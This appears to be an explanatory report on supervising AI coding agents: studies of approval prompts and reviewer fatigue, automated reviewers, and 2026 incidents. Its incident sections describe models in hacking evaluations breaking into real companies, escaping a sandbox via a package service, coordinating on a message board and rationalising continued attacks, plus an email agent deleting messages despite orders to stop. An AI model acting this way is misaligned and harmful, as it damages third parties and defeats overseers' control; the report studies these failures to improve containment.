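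Anthropic prefers the second reading, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. If they had just stopped caring, one would expect them to interrupt less. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched their agent's output and intervened when needed, so many developers at least see themselves as monitoring their agents.

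However, the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Users who approve everything automatically have no prompt to refuse, so they have to interrupt the agent to object. Some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals that would have happened at a prompt. Without figures for both interruptions and refusals, nobody can tell whether experienced users object to more or fewer of the agent's actions.

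Anthropic itself offers other explanations for the change. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the change may be people setting up the product as they had wanted it from the start. The most experienced users may also have differed from casual users from the beginning. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

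Independent records support the idea that people stay involved, but not that they interrupt more with practice. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and this rate was stable over the eight months of data. They pushed back after the agent had finished responding to about 46% of prompts, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure. They did this about as often in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. These developers were early adopters who chose to be recorded, so others may be more passive.

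The kind of problem that monitoring catches matters for containment. In Anthropic's study, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed. The results were more mixed in Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, where about half said they had intervened because an agent changed more than they had requested, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

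Monitoring can also be too slow to prevent damage. The median turn in the data from Baumann and colleagues lasted about 20 seconds, and a single command can finish in a fraction of that. If an agent in bypass mode runs `rm -rf build ../old-assets`, a developer who is watching closely will see the photographs disappear but won't be able to prevent it. Moving from approval to monitoring is therefore sensible for code under version control, where edits can be undone, but it is a poor way to protect anything the developer can't recover.

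Fatigue could make extra approval prompts harmful. Turan modelled a reviewer who tires as requests pile up and found that safety rose and then fell as the system sent more actions for review. In the same model, an attacker could hide one malicious request among many others. These results depend on the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan presents them as a reason to study real people.

Both readings can be true of the same developer, who may watch the code closely and still approve prompts without reading them carefully. Wu and colleagues propose testing whether people who watch and interrupt read approval requests less closely, and whether anyone's reading gets worse as requests accumulate within a session. Following the same users from their first week would help, but this is now harder with Claude Code because new users start in auto mode by default, so many will never go through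 a period of approving each action by hand.

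## Do people catch a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

In Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, 910 of the 1,053 paid testers approved it. The company published the results in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor, and they were told they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't their own. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation focused on their answers to permission prompts.

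Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode's reviewing model then evaluated the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. With this many people, the margin of error for the testers' rate is about two percentage points either way.

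Each tester faced one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether one tester in seven is reliably careful or every tester notices about one dangerous command in seven. Choosing careful reviewers would help an employer only in the first case. It is also unclear how skilled the testers were, since they are "professional testers" in the announcement but "paid developers" in the caption of Anthropic's chart. Their skill matters because people who can't read a shell command are unlikely to refuse it for the right reason.

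### Would a person behind the reviewer help?

Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, and the other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, having a person check everything the automated reviewer allowed would have stopped six more commands, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. These checks would cause a great many interruptions and add very little protection.

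The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the reviewer's, they should have caught about 16 of its 116 misses, but they caught six. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce, which suggests that both tend to miss the same commands. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one unusual command could account for most of the 116 misses.

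Research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items, offers a possible explanation. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and that only more time and attention are likely to help. They miss hard-to-see targets more consistently. A second check should therefore help more with random lapses than with commands that look harmless to everyone.

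Letting a person overrule the reviewer could be much worse than having no person involved. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked, so if their answers had been final, only 137 of the 1,053 commands would have been stopped. That is a worst case, because a real prompt could tell the person that the reviewer had objected. Most browser users turned back at malware and phishing warnings, which are nearly always right. The testers weren't told about the reviewer's objections, so the experiment can't show how much telling them would help.

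Claude Code raises a similar problem when it starts prompting the user after three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session. The user has to start judging commands just after the agent has requested several that the reviewer blocked as dangerous.

### The fall within a session

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat. Anthropic presents this as people doing worse as sessions get longer, which fits laboratory research on habituation.

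But these are different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anyone who reached 50 prompts had a long session, and people with long sessions may have been less careful from the start. For example, someone who approves every prompt immediately will get through more of them than someone who stops to read.

Suppose careful testers block 25% of dangerous commands, hasty testers block 5%, and nobody changes during the session. If 60% of the testers who meet the command early are careful, that group will block 17%. If only hasty testers reach 50 prompts, the group that meets the command that late will block 5%. These results match Anthropic's figures without any habituation. The example is extreme, since some careful testers presumably also had long sessions, and the real decline may well come from both habituation and a difference in who reaches 50 prompts.

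Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found a way to separate the two in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, a study of how 360 specialists read mammograms (breast X-rays) from more than a million women. They repeated their analysis using only sessions above a minimum length, so that short sessions by one kind of reader couldn't distort the comparison. They also used data in which two specialists had read the same batch in opposite orders, in case difficult mammograms tended to come first.

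The specialists' cancer detection rate stayed steady over 200 mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. They got faster, from about 74 seconds per woman to 55, and called back fewer healthy women for further tests. Of four earlier studies of real monitoring work that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues review, two found some decline in detection and two found none.

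A decline is therefore not inevitable, although the specialists had advantages that developers lack. Finding cancer was their whole job, and they chose their own pace and breaks. A developer has to answer prompts as they appear, in the middle of other work.

Anthropic could run a similar check on its own data by looking only at testers who went past 50 prompts and comparing those who saw the dangerous command early with those who saw it late. If the command's position was random, a remaining difference would be good evidence that people get worse at catching dangerous commands as a session goes on.

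*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides some evidence, though it concerns finished code. It tracked 400 people over time as they reviewed pull requests from AI agents (proposed code changes that someone checks before they are added to a project). Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, and the agents' changes didn't get smaller, so general leniency or easier work is unlikely to explain the rise.

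Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to arrive, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. *Habituation at the Gate* interprets this as reviewers spending less time inspecting code while their queue grows. That is plausible, but the rising approval rate could also mean that reviewers have learned which of an agent's changes need little checking.

Even if habituation caused the whole decline in Anthropic's experiment, it would explain only part of the result, because testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it about 83% of the time. Shorter sessions might bring approvals back down to that rate, but people would still miss most dangerous commands.

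### How far can the 13.6% be trusted?

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them more willing to approve. A developer who could lose the only copy of some photographs has more reason to read the whole line. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested a milder version of this with people who had no medical training. Those who read about the importance of breast screening before looking for cancers in mammograms missed fewer cancers than those who hadn't, with no detectable increase in false alarms. Each group had only 20 people, but the result suggests that people search more carefully when they think it matters.

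Some testers may also have approved the command because they thought the test environment contained nothing worth protecting. If they were right, approving it was not really a mistake. The experiment still counts it as one, so the results may understate how well people judge danger on a machine they care about.

Keeping the purpose hidden makes the experiment more realistic. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of how people recognise phishing emails, notes that telling participants the aim of the research makes them more suspicious. In real work, nobody warns developers that the next prompt is dangerous. However, developers generally know they are responsible for protecting their own laptop. A tester who thought the job was only to write code may have assumed that somebody else was handling security, which would lower the number of refusals.

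Other parts of the design could have made the dangerous command easier to catch. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The new text may also have looked out of place, and a command unrelated to the task should be easier for both a person and the automated reviewer to notice. In the earlier deletion example, the request to remove `old-assets` grew out of the agent's task, so a developer might easily accept it.

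A bigger gap in the published results is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would catch as many dangerous actions on average as the testers did, without recognising any danger. If the testers refused only 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, then the dangerous text made them about four and a half times as likely to refuse, and at least some of them were reading the prompts.

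The same applies to the automated reviewer, since a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate report by Anthropic that the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions in real use. If it behaved similarly in the experiment, it distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones very well.

Anthropic was also promoting the product that did better in the test. This matters most for the choice of commands, which the announcement doesn't list. If they closely matched the reviewer's written rules, the reviewer would have had an advantage over people who had never seen those rules. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, so miscounting is less of a worry, but Anthropic still decided which results to publish. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his weblog that he found it easy to believe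 auto mode is safer than constant approval, but noted that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the announcement's other main claim, about resistance to prompt injection.

The figure for developers working on their own projects is probably higher than 13.6%, mainly because they have something to lose, but it would have to be much higher to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

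### A game in which a third of the commands were dangerous

People did much better in a browser game from the software blog Scale X, in which the player supervises a coding agent and has 60 seconds to approve or deny its commands. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, August 2026) covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. Around 34% of the commands were threats, so a typical play included about ten decisions and three or four threats.

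The average player missed one threat in three, although the rate depended on the kind of threat:

| Kind of command | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as wiping the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the machine, such as planting a scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project, such as reading stored cloud passwords | 35.0% |

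Players missed fewer than one in eight of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the commands that the company called clearly dangerous. The two sets of commands differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that people can recognise a dangerous command.

The pattern in the table also makes sense, because a command that deletes everything looks alarming, while one that reads a file looks much like the hundreds of harmless reads that agents perform. Players most often missed a command that ran a script from the project's own settings. Most players approved it even though the game displayed the script's harmful contents just above the prompt.

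Players also refused many harmless commands. Wauters found that 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine command to clear out a folder of build files 45% of the time. Anyone who refused that often at work would soon find the agent useless or turn the prompts off. Another 7% of players approved everything.

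Unlike people doing normal work, players knew they were looking for threats and lost points for mistakes in either direction. The time limit probably made them miss more threats. They also chose to play, many presumably after seeing the game on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so they may know or care more about security than most.

The data are also slightly unreliable. Scale X's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the post that introduced the game, mentions that a few people submitted fake scores without playing, including one who claimed to have reviewed 465 commands in a minute. A few fake scores would hardly affect an average over 40,000 plays, but some of the labels are also questionable. The game counted reading a shell settings file as a threat, though this is harmless for developers who keep no passwords there. Players had no real machine to check, so they couldn't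 tell which case applied.

Misses in the game fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end. Wauters grouped the plays by how many commands the player completed, and the rise appeared in every group. It is therefore less likely to be a side effect of mixing fast and slow players, which remains a possible explanation for Anthropic's figures. But the rise came just as time ran out, and Wauters acknowledges that players may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands. A minute is also very short for studying fatigue.

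### Why people miss rare things

About every third command in the game was a threat, while Anthropic's experiment had one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts, or less than 2%. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists have studied this tendency extensively and call it the prevalence effect, or the low-prevalence effect.

People are more likely to miss a given target when targets are rare. The standard demonstration is a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which Kunar (2022) describes in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. People searched images for a target and missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

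This also happens to experts doing their real jobs. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work, so cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed only 12%.

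The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. But the radiologists missed more in the clinic, even though they had more reason to be careful there because they thought the patients were real. All six readers in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were detectable. A similar study of developers would plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in their ordinary work over several months. The developers would believe their own files were at stake, which would avoid the main weakness of Anthropic's experiment.

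Rarity seems mainly to change how much evidence people want before they call something a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. Effects tended to be larger in the smaller studies, so the published average may be somewhat too high.

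This reluctance is often sensible, since a command that looks slightly odd is usually harmless. But approving a harmful command can do far more damage than questioning a harmless one, and people who habitually judge by how often danger occurs overlook that difference.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. A developer gets a rough version of this feedback when an approved command runs and nothing seems to go wrong, which makes approval look correct again. This feedback can be false, since a command that secretly copies a password may look just as successful as one that doesn't.

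People can miss very rare targets most of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a phone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection depended on how often each particular item appeared, so a developer who has learned to watch for deletions may still miss a kind of dangerous command they have never seen.

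Rarity alone probably can't explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. In the 2005 experiment and in the hospital, people missed about 30% of targets at 1% prevalence, far less than the testers' 86%. They knew what to look for and that finding it was their task. The testers had a coding task to finish, and many may not have been looking for danger.

Kunar and colleagues report that slowing people down did little to reduce the effect in earlier experiments, so a short delay before the "yes" button becomes active may not help much. Having two people search the same image did reduce misses. In Kunar and colleagues' own experiments, telling participants that they were missing too many cancers, whether or not this was true, also reduced misses but produced more false alarms.

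Automated safeguards can worsen the prevalence effect for people who check what the safeguards miss. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people process 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because software that removes most attacks leaves people worse at spotting the rest.

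If one in every 1,000 of an agent's requests is dangerous and an automated reviewer blocks 89% of those, a developer who checks everything the reviewer allows will see about one dangerous request in every 9,000. The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw one in a single session and caught only six of the 116 that the reviewer had missed, so a developer who sees them less often may do even worse. Showing people only the doubtful requests should help, because a larger share of the prompts they see would be dangerous.

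## What happens when operators are wrong about where the boundary is?

In several 2026 incidents, no one received a prompt like those in the approval experiments, because the people in charge believed that something else already contained the agent. The best-documented cases come from tests of AI models' hacking ability. In these tests, staff run an agent in a closed environment, often thousands of times and without watching each run, so they rely heavily on being right about what contains the agent.

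### A limit that no machine enforced

Anthropic tests new models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The security company Irregular built some of these exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the open connection.

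Agents broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

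A network limit needs a component that refuses connections, such as a firewall or a proxy. Here the limit existed only as a sentence in Anthropic's prompt and an assumption at Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the environment, so each could check its own part and find nothing wrong. The sentence about internet access would have looked correct to anyone at Anthropic who read it, because it matched what they believed. Even reporters assumed there had been a barrier. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction explaining that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their test environment.

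It is less clear what Irregular's staff assumed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as unintentional, but also defends controlled access as sometimes essential for a realistic test. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that the AI companies and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. The source said the evaluations were "typically internet-enabled" and that the two sides had left it ambiguous how to run them. If so, they may have disagreed about what the normal setup was. Such a disagreement is harder to notice than a wrong setting, because neither side would see anything unusual.

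Other companies relied on the same limit, which was not in place. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models, also told they had no internet access, had attacked a real website from Irregular's environment. In September, Google confirmed three such incidents from May. Irregular says all these disclosures concern one underlying issue, so they should not count as separate failures of judgement. It also traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three incidents in three different scenarios.

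### Why nobody noticed for months

Irregular says that agents left the simulation in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced runs, usually after hundreds of turns. If an agent never tries to go online, the transcript looks the same whether the network is open or closed. Thousands of uneventful runs would therefore have seemed to confirm that the environment was sealed, although they showed only that agents rarely tried to go online.

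The usual monitoring tools were of little use because the agents were supposed to be attacking something, and Irregular explains that these tools flag most of the legitimate activity in a hacking exercise as suspicious. Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations. It normally checks that a fictional company name doesn't belong to a real company, but this check missed the little-known website. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished.

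Anthropic discovered the error because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had got out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching its old transcripts. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and by the following day it had found the six runs that made up the three incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

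That search, which Anthropic had used AI agents to carry out quickly, missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. According to a later Anthropic assessment, staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

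### How much did the false sentence matter?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It argued that a model told it has no internet access may reasonably mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise.

Anthropic has since withdrawn part of this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions didn't change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

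Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, and almost never questioned that assumption. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The research model that stopped on its own may have done so by chance, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

The false sentence therefore probably contributed, but it doesn't explain everything. Because the network was open and the usual safeguards were deliberately off, little besides the model's own restraint protected real companies from the agent. Anthropic had not planned to depend on that restraint, and its pre-release tests had not shown how weak it could be.

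### OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI's operators were right that a machine enforced their limit. When OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it wrote that the tests ran in "a highly isolated environment". Agents could use the network only to install software packages, through a service OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had tested and validated the sandbox.

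The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the service they were allowed to use. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems.

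OpenAI's staff knew where the limit was enforced but overestimated its strength. This mistake is more forgivable than Anthropic's, since anyone inspecting the settings would have found the sandbox configured as intended. How long the mistake lasted is harder to excuse. An internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

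In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage of the package service. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, the evaluations resumed, and by 8 July agents were online again. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board the agents had set up to communicate with one another, although the internal team had seen activity on it in May. So OpenAI had evidence that its boundary leaked, but the people deciding whether to restart did not have all of it. The two teams at OpenAI were in much the same position as Anthropic and Irregular.

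Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it linked the activity to Hugging Face, which had publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, also examined the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Their work therefore can't establish why the warnings in May and June had so little effect.

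### When the network is open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a related problem in late July. It deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

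The institute counted 19 events in which models from two companies went beyond the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of them, which included registering accounts with outside services. The institute's staff knew the network was open, but they intended the models to stay inside the simulated network, and that limit was partly unstated.

They also found out much sooner than Anthropic did. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection. One case can't prove that knowing the connection was open led to earlier detection, but people who know a connection is open have a reason to watch it.

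### "Confirm before acting"

Individual users can make a similar mistake without a partner or test environment. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails.

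Yue sent messages ordering the agent to stop, and Krebs on Security (2026) mentions screenshots of her pleading with it. These messages were also written instructions, and they worked no better than the first. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote, and she had to run to the computer hosting the agent.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced boundary. That is correct, although it is unclear from Yue's post whether she thought any software would enforce the instruction or simply trusted the agent to follow it. She had some reason to trust the agent, which had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. But that record could only show that the model usually complied. Like the thousands of quiet runs in Irregular's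 environment, it gave no information about what would happen when the model didn't.

An agent needs only permission to read emails to suggest which ones to delete. If Yue had given the agent permission to read but not delete her emails, the mail service would have blocked the deletions whether or not the agent followed her instruction.

### What the incidents can and cannot show

| Case | Where the operators placed the limit | What enforced it | How the error came to light |
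|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | A test environment without internet access | Nothing | A search of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI | A sandbox that allowed only package installation | The sandbox, until agents got through it | A security alert, after earlier warnings had not ended the tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | The edge of the simulated network | Nothing that kept agents off outside services | Monitoring of data transfers |
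| Email deletion | An instruction to wait for approval | Nothing | Yue saw her emails disappearing |

In all four cases, people discovered the error from something the agent had done, not by testing the limit. Incidents are a poor guide to how often operators are wrong, because a missing boundary causes no incident if no agent goes past where it should be.

Anthropic reported that Claude went out of bounds in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often Anthropic's staff were wrong about containment. They may have been wrong about every run in Irregular's misconfigured environment, including those in which Claude stayed within bounds. Anthropic hasn't published how many runs had an open connection.

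A few wrong beliefs about the boundary are known to have done little harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company checked recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Anthropic might never have looked for them without the July incidents, and misconfigurations that no model used would be even harder to find in transcripts.

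The hacking tests also differ from ordinary work because the companies had reduced the models' safeguards and told them to attack something. Anthropic considers the models' behaviour in those tests unlikely in normal use. Yue's agent did its damage during an everyday chore, but her case became news partly because of her job. Many people have presumably given an agent the same instruction and had no trouble.

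### What the labs changed

Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Its most important change is to require every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit, among other practices, to verifying the sandbox's isolation before each evaluation. By default, the environment should be able to contact only the model itself. Partners should also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

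A basic version of the isolation check is to try to contact an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. This would very probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environment before the first run. It would not have exposed OpenAI's problem, because the direct route to the internet was closed and the weakness was in a permitted service. OpenAI now says it is investing in continuous automated attacks on its own isolation. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", since agents will be much more capable in six months. She wants developers to work on the models' motive to cheat as well.

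Anthropic also requires partners to confirm that an exercise can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it. OpenAI's findings support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access". If the network is open by mistake, the claim is false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated, while the instruction still applies. Neither wording blocks a connection, so Anthropic has added a classifier. If the agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

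Automated monitors can also be wrong about where the boundary is. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Because the model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, the monitors treated the environment as simulated and found no real harm.

Irregular plans to work with its customers to document the setup and assumptions of each exercise, which addresses the original misunderstanding most directly. It also plans to recheck fictional company names before each run, in case someone has since registered a matching web address.

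OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run when evidence casts doubt on a boundary, and who can approve restarting it. Under a new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. If such an alert counted as severe under the new rule, they would need evidence that it was safe to continue.

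## Do advance rules, sandboxes or automated reviewers protect better than prompts?

After these incidents, the AI companies mostly added safeguards that don't need a person to approve each action. Users can similarly write rules in advance, confine the agent in a sandbox, make its changes reversible, or have a second model review its actions. The evidence favours sandboxes for whatever they cover and automated reviewers for plainly dangerous commands, although much of it comes from vendors. The evidence on rules that ordinary users write for themselves is less encouraging.

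### Rules written in advance

Users who set a standing rule make the decision before the agent is waiting for an answer, so haste and habituation should matter less. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and tidying up. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet or reading the user's bank transactions.

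Participants used one of three permission systems:

- **Per-action approval:** the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

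| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the order and type of action, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 32 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The automated reviewer in this study never blocked anything itself, so the result is weak evidence about Claude Code's auto mode, which does block actions.

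Standing rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under standing rules, participants had approved 133 at a prompt. The "never" and "do it automatically" rules did fairly well, blocking 31 of the 46 overreach actions they decided. "Never" would have been the ideal rule for private information, since no required action fell into that category, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask me first". That choice was reasonable because they couldn't have known, when they wrote the rule, that no required action would involve private information.

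People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40% under per-action approval, which is harder to explain. The two sets of prompts aren't directly comparable, because anyone who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, leaving those decisions to people who were more open to such requests. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if people had refused every overreach action that didn't produce a prompt, the approval rate under standing rules would have been 54%. Perhaps people who had asked for a prompt took its appearance as a sign that the system was working, though the experiment can't show this.

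Recruitment is another weakness. Yan first assigned people to the three systems at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone because it was small. The gap with per-action approval was 25 points in the original sample, so the later recruits didn't create it. But only 16 of the 94 people in that sample had standing rules, when about 31 would be expected if the software gave each system an equal chance. Some people may have quit when they had to write rules, and those who stayed could differ from those who left.

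The study also counts some helpful actions as overreach. One was phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which all 31 people in the standing-rules group who saw the prompt approved. Someone who approved a lounge pass may also have wanted one. The blocking rate therefore measures how closely people kept the assistant to its original task, not how much harm they prevented. No participant's real money or files were at stake.

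Still, people didn't always stick to the limits they had stated. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how an assistant should handle similar situations. Participants with standing rules later approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take on its own. Some may have changed their minds after seeing the details.

"Ask me first" is easy to misunderstand because it sits between "do it automatically" and "never", so it looks like a moderate limit. It blocks an action only if the person says no. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three systems, with no reliable difference between standing rules and the other two, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of protection. Yan suggests showing people examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce and offering narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient.

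### Rules learned from past decisions

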